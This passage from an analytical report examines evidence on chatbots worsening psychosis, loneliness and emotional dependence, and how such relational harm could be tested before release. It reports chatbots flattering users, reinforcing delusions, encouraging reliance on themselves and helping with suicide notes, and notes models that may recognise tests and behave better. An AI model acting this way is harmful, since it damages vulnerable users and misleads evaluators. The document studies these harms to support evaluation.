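|---|---|
| It worsened symptoms the patient already had | 18 |
| The patient's delusions were about the AI | 6 |
| It set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| None of the study's categories | 1 |

For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. The difference could also arise because doctors ask new patients more questions about their lives and so hear more about chatbots.

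The study can't give a reliable rate because it counted patients only if a clinician had written about AI, and few clinicians had reason to ask about it in 2023. Bergson and colleagues note that their 0.013% is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, which means little because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages in a week.

The problem would be very rare if the three recorded cases of new illness were the only ones, but not if doctors recorded only one case in a hundred. The study is stronger evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing psychosis than that they commonly cause psychosis in healthy people.

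### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a voice with a professional manner, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the history of technology.

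The researchers scored loneliness from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. They also measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the revised version of a March 2025 paper, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so the small differences in the March version are not reliable evidence that one design is safer than another. In that version, the voice groups did slightly better than the text group. For example, the engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by an estimated 0.11 points, after adjustment for how long people used the chatbot. Personal conversations appeared to raise loneliness by 0.03 points.

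In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. In the March analysis, the coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for time with others, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. The analysis adjusted for participants' scores at the start, so the results don't simply reflect lonely people using ChatGPT more from the beginning. But it couldn't rule out events during the month that affected both wellbeing and use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

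The trial can't establish whether chatbots make people lonely, because it didn't assign anyone to heavy use and everyone in it used a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The participants also used ChatGPT very little compared with the people in the lawsuits and case reports. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After a week, their mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. A month of light use is unlikely to reveal the effects of spending every evening with a chatbot for a year.

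### Following users for a year

Two studies from 2026 followed people for longer. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. The sample was 2,149 people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

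Folk and Dunn found different results with their two measures of loneliness. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call the work exploratory and urge caution. The second result fits the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots at least as well as the idea that chatbots make people lonely.

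In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They found no direct association between how much people used the chatbots at the start and their later well-being, but they did find an indirect one, through less time with other people in person.

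The indirect association between chatbot use and well-being, through time spent with others, is small. Zhang and colleagues report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation more time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives about −0.02, so a fairly heavy user would score about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower on well-being through this route, a difference few people would notice in themselves.

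The order of events is also uncertain, because those three measurements all come from the second survey. A man who has become depressed may then see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same data. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among companion users who have few social ties and seek emotional support from AI. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly describes dependence and lost human contact as harms documented in some groups of users but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects".

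### Benefits, and what people would otherwise do

Chatbots have helped people in some trials. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without one, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. These effects are moderate and far larger than the harm Zhang and colleagues estimated.

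There are good reasons not to rely heavily on that result. ChatGPT's advantage on another depression scale was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant. The changes in anxiety and well-being were not significant either. Participants knew which group they were in, so people given a chatbot may have expected to feel better. The comparison of ChatGPT with no chatbot was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes tested.

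In a trial on several university campuses, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI program designed to support students' well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester even in the control group, probably because students made friends, but it fell faster among students with the program. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the program with the whole decline. The same problem makes the fall in loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial hard to interpret.

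The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that the texting group's loneliness fell by around 9%.

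These results are compatible, because the effect of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. Suppose an evening with a chatbot reduces a person's loneliness by 2 points, an evening with a friend reduces it by 5, and an evening of television doesn't change it. Someone who would have watched television ends up 2 points less lonely with the chatbot, and someone who would have seen a friend ends up 3 points lonelier. If 30% of users would have seen friends and the rest would have watched television, the average user ends up half a point less lonely. If the split is 50-50, the average user ends up half a point lonelier, even though the chatbot is just as comforting.

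Many people who use a chatbot for emotional support may have no good alternative. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help, and that waits for treatment average more than three months. For someone on a waiting list, it is often fair to compare using a chatbot with getting no help at all, but for the divorced man who stopped ringing his friends, the fair comparison is with talking to them.

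What users say about chatbots can't show how much harm emotional and social use causes. Most people in the surveys behind *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found chatbots helpful and few reported bad experiences, but the paper warns that feeling helped does not show that a chatbot works. Users don't know how they would have felt without it. Their ratings also call for caution, because Sharma and colleagues found that people often gave good ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

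### How much depends on the relative risk

A simple formula shows which unknown matters most:

excess harm = people exposed × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

The baseline rate is how often the harm would occur among these people without the chatbot. The relative risk is the rate with the chatbot divided by the baseline rate. If 3% of a group would be depressed without a chatbot and 3.3% are depressed with one, the relative risk is 1.1. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value below 1 means the chatbot prevents more harm than it causes.

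The number of people exposed depends on what counts as exposure. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people showed signs of heightened attachment. Exposure could also include everyone who talks to a chatbot about their mental health, which *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts at roughly 25% to 50% of people, based on surveys in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A quarter of 800 million weekly users would be 200 million.

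The table uses a baseline of 3%, the approximate worldwide share of people with depression. All three relative risks are assumptions, chosen only to show how the result changes.

| Assumed relative risk | Extra people with depression, if 1.2 million are exposed | Extra people with depression, if 200 million are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.9 | 3,600 fewer | 600,000 fewer |
| Middle: 1.1 | 3,600 more | 600,000 more |
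| High: 1.5 | 18,000 more | 3 million more |

Better data on exposure or the baseline would change the size of these totals. Attached users are probably more depressed than average to begin with, and if their baseline were 20%, the middle estimate for them would rise from 3,600 to 24,000. But only the relative risk determines whether chatbots do harm or good, and none of the studies above measures it well. The evidence is compatible with a relative risk of either 0.9 or 1.1.

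Even a small effect on a rare, severe harm matters when many people are exposed. Assume 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 200 million users, that would be 20,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died, and some of their families would reasonably suspect that it had contributed. A relative risk of 0.95 would prevent 1,000 of these deaths, while a relative risk of 1.05 would add 1,000, as many as the expected loss from the pandemic in the invented example that favoured the narrow frameworks.

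Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If 5% of the 200 million users had a relative risk of 2 and the rest had a relative risk of about 0.95, the average would be almost exactly 1. About 300,000 people would be depressed because of chatbots, and about as many others would have avoided depression because of them. A company that looked only at the average would miss the harm, although it might be able to protect the vulnerable group without taking the benefit from everyone else.

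### A study that could settle the question

The most useful study would be a large randomised trial that lasts at least a year and includes people who don't use a chatbot for support. Because it would be unethical to push vulnerable people into dependence, researchers could instead recruit people who already talk to a chatbot most evenings and offer a random half of them money or practical help to cut back. Some would ignore the offer, so the researchers would compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not. Among newer users, a company could randomly assign a plainer or a more companionable version of the same product.

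Participants would need to report regularly on their mood, their beliefs and how they spend their time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that chatbot risks usually build up over days or weeks, so surveys only at the beginning and end could miss a crisis in between. Records of how people spend their evenings would show whether time with the chatbot had replaced time with friends or television.

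Such a trial would have to be much larger than existing ones. The table below gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, based on the standard formula and the baseline rates assumed above.

| Outcome | Relative risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.5 | 2,500 |
| Depression | 1.1 | 53,000 |
| Suicide within a year | 2 | 235,000 |
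| Suicide within a year | 1.05 | 64 million |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial with tens of thousands of people, but not one large enough to detect a 5% increase in suicide, so researchers would have to study deaths and psychosis differently. They could ask every patient who arrives at a group of hospitals with a first psychotic episode for permission to read their chats from the previous year, then compare those chats with the chats of similar people who stayed well. Message dates would help show whether the delusion appeared before the chatbot began to agree with it. Bergson and colleagues also call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs.

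OpenAI and its competitors have the users and records needed for this research, but also a financial interest in the results. Outside researchers would therefore need to decide in advance which outcomes to measure and have the right to publish whatever they find. They would also need to know which model each participant used and when, because a company may replace its model several times a year and the newer one may respond quite differently to a lonely user.

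## Whether relational harm can be measured before release

Before release, a company has to rely on methods faster than a year-long trial of chatbot users, because it may replace the model within months. It can score single replies, hold conversations with simulated users, study logs from earlier models, or run short trials with people. OpenAI tracks a risk in its Preparedness Framework only if test results correspond closely to the potential for severe harm, so the case for including relational harm depends partly on how good these methods are. They show fairly well how a model treats a lonely or deluded user, but much less about what happens to that user over the following months.

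### Scoring single replies

In the simplest method, evaluators collect messages that could draw out a harmful reply and send each one to the model. A person or an AI judge (another model that applies written rules) then decides whether each reply breaks a rule. The score is the share of replies that do. This method takes few enough resources to repeat for every new version of a model.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *EUDAIMONIA* by writing a code of conduct for chatbots. They consulted more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at several AI companies, and lawyers involved in court cases over harm to young users. The code requires a chatbot to be open about not being human, to protect the user's relationships with other people, and not to prolong a conversation for its own sake. A judge can check nine of its requirements from a single reply, including bans on flattery and on claims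 to have a body or a daily routine.

To find realistic messages, the researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. A series of AI filters reduced about 561,000 casual English conversations to 1,047 candidates in which ChatGPT's first reply had broken a requirement. Removing near-duplicates left 322 real messages. The researchers then used AI models to write another 647 based on real ones. Seven people who saw a real and an AI-written message side by side picked the real one only 29% of the time, so the AI-written messages were at least convincing to people.

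When Huang and colleagues first released the test in May 2026, the best of 22 models broke the code in about 27% of checks. They have since added four models. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, broke it in 13.8% of checks, while Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, had the worst rate, 67.3%. GPT‑6 Astra's rate was 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5's was 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general capability index. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no real difference. Some habits are harder to change. Even Grok 4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the checks where a user treated it as a real person.

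These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often users encounter such replies, because the researchers chose messages to which at least one older model had replied badly. The verdicts also changed in about 22% of comparisons when the researchers slightly rephrased the messages.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the company's clinician-built test as a response to earlier evaluations that concentrated on emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* explains how the test works. It contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and just over half involve no acute problem. For each conversation, two psychologists or psychiatrists independently wrote criteria for a good response and a third reviewed them. The experts gave each helpful or harmful behaviour a value between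 −10 and 10. OpenAI then generated four responses per model and had GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of its own models, grade them.

OpenAI's MentalHealthBench includes criteria for respecting a user's autonomy and checking beliefs against reality, so it covers some of the behaviour behind relational harm. OpenAI found that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI wrote the test, chose the grader and published the results, so Diario TI is right to caution against treating the scores as independent clinical validation.

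OpenAI had already used numerical scores of this kind when it updated ChatGPT in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. A company that can measure this could also set a minimum score for release.

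A single reply, though, reveals little about a relationship. Suppose the divorced man writes that he has had a bad day, and the chatbot answers that it is always there if he wants to talk. That is kind on the first evening, but on the hundredth, when he has stopped ringing his friends, the same words may help keep him away from them. A judge who sees only one exchange can't tell which evening it came from.

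### Conversations with simulated users

Multi-turn evaluation scores a chatbot over a whole conversation. Evaluators write a persona with a history, a state of mind and perhaps a false belief, and an AI model plays that person. The model starts a conversation with the chatbot and continues it, often for ten exchanges or more. A judge scores the chatbot's replies. Evaluators run each persona many times because the same opening can lead to different conversations.

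Huang and colleagues used this method to test how well a chatbot's first reply predicts its later ones. They had a simulated user continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. The chatbot later broke a requirement in 82.4% of cases where its first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where its first reply had met it. A good first reply is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot will keep meeting the requirement.

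Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested whether a chatbot's behaviour changes as a user's delusion develops. Their preprint appeared on 15 April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, they used published cases and advice from psychiatrists to create "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn fictional user with no history of psychosis. Lee starts out curious about odd ideas and gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. The researchers sent five models the same kinds of worrying messages in a new conversation, after some shared history, and after a long series of chats.

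GPT‑4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tested as high-risk, while GPT‑5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*. Luke Nicholls, the lead author, concludes that developers can prevent this kind of failure. The contrast between OpenAI's GPT‑4o and GPT‑5.2 Instant supports his conclusion, but the test used one persona with one central delusion, so it can't show how the models would treat someone whose problem was loneliness or jealousy.

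Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, ran a much larger test and announced the results on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support.

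Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but were less reliable when the danger was indirect. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction or farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Transluce found GPT‑5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, the two behaviours closest to relational harm. The same summary reports OpenAI's own finding that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

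The company mpathic found a similar weakness using 300 role-play conversations about suicide, written by fifty clinicians and each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models mpathic tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. This is worrying for relational harm, which usually develops without any single alarming message.

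Simulation lets evaluators test situations that would be unethical to create for real people, before anyone has used the model. But the persona and the AI playing it determine how dependent the simulated user is. If he becomes more isolated during the test, that reflects another model's prediction of human behaviour. Pat Pataranutaporn, whose team simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases, presents the work as a first step in the absence of better data and good human studies, according to MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis*.

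### What logs add

Logs record the behaviour of real people. Researchers take a sample of conversations, remove identifying details as far as they can, and use an AI classifier to label signs of harm. They check some of the labels by hand, then count the signs of harm. Sharma and colleagues did this with Claude conversations, and OpenAI uses a similar method for its weekly estimates of attachment and distress.

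With enough messages from the same person, researchers can also see the order of events in the logs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the chats of people who had shown delusional thinking to model how the person and the chatbot influenced each other, and how that influence built up or faded. The model helps explain how a delusional spiral might work, but it can't show how common spirals are, because everyone in the sample had already been in one.

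*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which analyzed 35,390 excerpts from companion chats, defines relational harm as damage to a person's relationships or to their capacity to form them. Both kinds of damage happen largely outside the chat, where logs don't record them. A log may show a man talking to a chatbot until midnight every day, but only he or his friends could say whether he used to spend those evenings with them.

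Logs come from models already in use, so they aren't direct evidence about a new model, but they can improve the tests it gets before release. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives each model the earlier part of a real conversation and scores what the model writes next. The conversations come from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Larger and newer models were not consistently better, and longer histories led to substantially more harmful responses. With "Lee", by contrast, the safer models grew more careful as the conversation went on, so a company shouldn't assume that longer conversations make its own model either safer or more harmful.

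Replaying old conversations to test a new model has two weaknesses. The 589 histories in *DelusionEval* come from only 18 people, and each person was replying to a chatbot other than the one being tested. If the new model had questioned the delusion on the first day, the person might never have written the later messages that the test uses.

### Trials with people

Only a trial can show that a chatbot changes its users. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the chatbot (or to none), measure an outcome such as loneliness before and after, and compare the groups. If the groups are large enough, differences in the volunteers' lives roughly cancel out. A company could run such a trial on an unreleased model if it has a few weeks and enough volunteers.

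How many people it needs depends on the size of the effect. The usual convention is 5% significance, which means that a chatbot with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in 20, and 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect four times in five. For a score such as loneliness, the number of people in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

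A difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations can matter across a population. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 3% of users score above the level at which a doctor would diagnose depression. If a chatbot raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, about 3.7% would score above that level, an increase of roughly 7,500 people per million users.

For an outcome that a person either has or doesn't have, the formula is

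n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. To detect a version that doubles OpenAI's weekly estimate of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.30%, a trial would need about 15,700 people per group. Smaller increases need far more.

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations in loneliness | 390 |
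| 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness | 1,570 |
| 0.02 standard deviations in loneliness | 39,200 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.30% | 15,700 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.18% | 287,000 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.165% | 1.1 million |

The OpenAI and MIT trial, which found no significant effect of its assigned conditions, had about 327 people in each of its three modes. By the first formula, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

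A company with OpenAI's resources could recruit a few thousand people before an important launch, which is enough to detect a modest change in average loneliness. It could not realistically recruit half a million to look for a 20% rise in attachment, and those participants would also have to use the new model long enough for attachment to develop.

### Rare outcomes and gradual release

Simulating conversations costs much less than recruiting volunteers, but it can still miss rare outcomes. If a model makes no serious mistake in 1,000 independent simulated conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. In 100 million real conversations, that rate would produce about 300,000 serious mistakes. Running more simulations lowers this upper limit only if the simulated users behave like real ones, including the unusual people with whom rare failures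 happen.

Companies therefore need to keep watching after release, but they can release a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a company gives a new version to 15,700 randomly chosen users and compares them with 15,700 who keep the old one. If the new version doubles the rate of heightened attachment, about 24 additional people will show signs of it in a week, and the company will probably detect the change. If the company releases the same version to all 800 million users at once, 1.2 million additional people will show signs of it in a week.

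With a larger group, the company could detect smaller changes. If it gave the new version to 1% of its users, or 8 million people, it could detect a rise from 0.150% to about 0.155%.

These calculations assume that the company can recognise attachment reliably, but OpenAI's detection system raises some false alarms. If a third of the 0.15% were false alarms, doubling the true cases would raise the measured rate only to 0.25%, and the company would need about 31,300 people per group. A week of data would also miss dependence that takes months to develop, so the company might have to keep the two groups separate for longer than it wants. Gradual release is still a much better way to find a rare harm than waiting for lawsuits.

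### Whether the scores mean anything

All the tests of replies and simulated conversations use a chatbot's behaviour as a stand-in for harm to people. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that a single bad reply need not harm anyone, and that measuring harm would require observing users over time. Their evidence linking chatbot behaviour to harm consists of court cases, expert opinion and research on human relationships, which has found that flattery and self-disclosure make people like each other more. It's reasonable to expect flattery and self-disclosure from a chatbot to have the same effect. But the evidence doesn't show that users of Grok 4.7 are less lonely than users of Grok 3. A chatbot that scores well by being distant might be worse for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

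A company could run a trial to check whether pre-release test scores predict relational harm. It could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot, one of which discourages human contact less often in tests, and ask after three months how much time they spend with friends. If users of the version that scored better spent more time with friends, the company could use the cheaper pre-release test with more confidence for later models.

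AI judges add another source of error. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main judge in *EUDAIMONIA*, so Huang and colleagues had two other models score the same replies. The table shows the share of replies that each judge marked as violations, for some of the models tested. The first row differs slightly from the main results because it includes only replies that all three judges could score.

| Judge | Grok 4.7 | GPT‑6 Astra | GPT‑5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 3 |
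|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 41.2% | 44.9% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 19.2% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 30.1% | 62.5% |

The judges largely agree on how the models rank, and all three put Grok 4.7 first. They disagree about how many replies are bad, so a rule blocking any model with more than 30% bad replies would block Claude Opus 5.5 under one judge but not under the other two. Claude may also score models from its own family slightly more leniently. After adjusting for GPT‑5.4's stricter scoring of all models, a gap of about 4 percentage points for the Claude Opus models remained unexplained. A company can address most of these problems by choosing a judge from another developer and using the same one for every release.

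AI judges aren't very good at assessing some requirements. In a second check, two people agreed 90% of the time on whether a reply was too flattering, but each AI judge agreed with people only 65% to 70% of the time. Since flattery is a common part of sycophancy, evaluators should have people review a sample of the AI judges' verdicts on it.

People don't always agree with one another, either. Pairs of people applying the written rules in *EUDAIMONIA* reached an agreement score of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), which tests whether AI systems help people manipulate partners or friends, reports a score of only 0.49 for judging whether an answer gave harmful help. Reviewers had to guess at someone's intentions and how a relationship would develop, and a harmful answer could look like ordinary advice.

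Deciding when reliance is unhealthy requires similar guesses. An elderly widow who talks to a chatbot each evening may be avoiding her neighbours, or she may have no neighbours she likes. Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by testing more specific behaviours. People who disagree about the widow might still agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell her to cancel a visit from her daughter.

### Testing the product people use

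Most automated tests use a model's application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use. Ordinary users get a chatbot with extra instructions, memory, filters and other features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found large differences between results from the API and the chat interface, and concluded that testing through the API alone is not enough. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study this difference. Most outside evaluators can't get such access.

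An API test would miss a product like ChatGPT for Teens, because most of it isn't in the model. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests that the children's advocacy group ran through ordinary accounts, using the same prompts before and after the launch. The two rounds ended on 17 August and 28 September and included more than 4,000 prompts in total.

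Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The results were mixed:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

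If each prompt ran once in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 10 percentage points, but could easily produce a 3-point fall. Even the larger falls may not be due to the teen features. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it didn't measure how much its reviewers agreed, and that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between rounds.

A separate set of 168 prompts tested how the chatbot behaves as a companion. OpenAI's rules say it should not encourage emotional dependence or suggest to a teenager that it has feelings. After the launch it reliably refused romantic role play, but otherwise its replies had barely changed. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much she talked to ChatGPT, it answered both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a risk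 from another person, but rarely when the risk was the tester's attachment to the chatbot. This is a simple and fairly convincing test of relational behaviour, and OpenAI could have run it before launch.

The dispute with OpenAI centres on alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI argues that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, then added this to a help page. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI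 also believes a technical problem may have delayed messages.

Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. It had also confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully live, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. It didn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI's objection weakens the alert test. The objection has little bearing on the companion prompts, because a delay in linking a parent's account wouldn't explain why ChatGPT talks like a friend.

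It is unclear which way the group's finances might bias its evaluations. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* notes that the group receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, which seems to give it a reason to be lenient.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. A persona who reveals a textbook set of symptoms in five messages doesn't sound much like a real user. Realistic messages should help, and a company can check for the problem afterwards by comparing test results with logs from the same model. Developers can also train a model on a public test, deliberately or not, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT‑6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on those too, so their progress probably doesn't come only from familiarity with the published questions.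 But the order of other models changed. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on single replies and 14th on the longer conversations.

### The standard for biological weapons

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have a similar gap between what evaluators measure and the harm they fear. Evaluators can check whether the model answers questions about laboratory work correctly, but they have to infer whether the answers would help a novice in a real laboratory, whether the novice would then make a pathogen, and whether an attack would follow.

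Hong and colleagues tested the first of these inferences in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, published in February 2026, and found no significant effect on the main outcome. With two equal groups, a trial that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If 10% of novices could complete a task without a model, the model would have to raise that to about 27% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an increase to 20% as reliably would take about 200 people per group. The result could therefore mean that the model gave no help, or that it gave an alarming amount of help that the trial was too small to detect.

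The companies still test for biological weapons, and they are right to, because an inconclusive trial is a poor reason to ignore a danger that could kill millions. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. But it would be inconsistent to accept this uncertainty for biological weapons and exclude emotional reliance because the trials on loneliness are inconclusive. The OpenAI and MIT trial had more than six times as many participants as the laboratory trial.

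Dangerous capabilities are in some ways easier to test for than relational harms. A laboratory procedure either works or fails, so experts have less to argue about. One clear demonstration establishes that a model can do something dangerous, but evaluators need many conversations to estimate how often it encourages dependence. They can also push a model to its limits to get a rough idea of what an attacker could achieve, but there is no equivalent test for a lonely user who isn't trying to get anything harmful from the chatbot. One advantage of relational tests is that a company can check them against what happens to its users after release.

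Other categories in the frameworks are no easier to measure than relational harm. A model that recognises a test could distort misalignment results just as easily, and no trial has shown how many deaths would follow if a model crossed OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI read its own criterion strictly, as requiring tests to track severe harm closely, it would have trouble keeping self-improvement on its list.

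Difficulty of measurement is therefore a weak reason for leaving relational harm out of a framework. Severity and the chance of correcting mistakes are better reasons, because they explain why a company might act on poor evidence about a pandemic but demand better evidence before delaying a chatbot. Even so, a company can set a useful rule without predicting a user's loneliness a year ahead. It can measure before launch whether a new model discourages human contact more often than the old one, and hold the release if it does. It can then use a gradual rollout to look for effects that its tests could not predict.

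## What equal evaluation resource would require inside a company

A company can hold back a model for discouraging human contact only if someone tests for this and someone has the power to act on the result. Critics who want companies to evaluate relational harm as seriously as biological weapons often ask for "equal" resources, but "equal" has several meanings that lead to different policies.

### Four meanings of "equal"

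Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on testing for biological weapons and $2 million on testing for emotional reliance, and only the biological tests can stop a launch.

| Meaning of "equal" | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Same budget and staff | Spend $11 million on each, or raise the smaller budget to $20 million |
| Same rigour | Give emotional reliance a written threat model, a preset threshold and expert-built tests, whatever they cost |
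| Same authority over release | Let a failed test of emotional reliance stop a launch |
| In proportion to expected harm | Estimate both harms and divide the money accordingly |

Giving both kinds of evaluation the same budget is the easiest policy to check, but probably the least sensible. Biological testing can require laboratory studies, while most tests of emotional reliance need only conversations, so a sum too small for biological testing could be more than the reliance tests can use.

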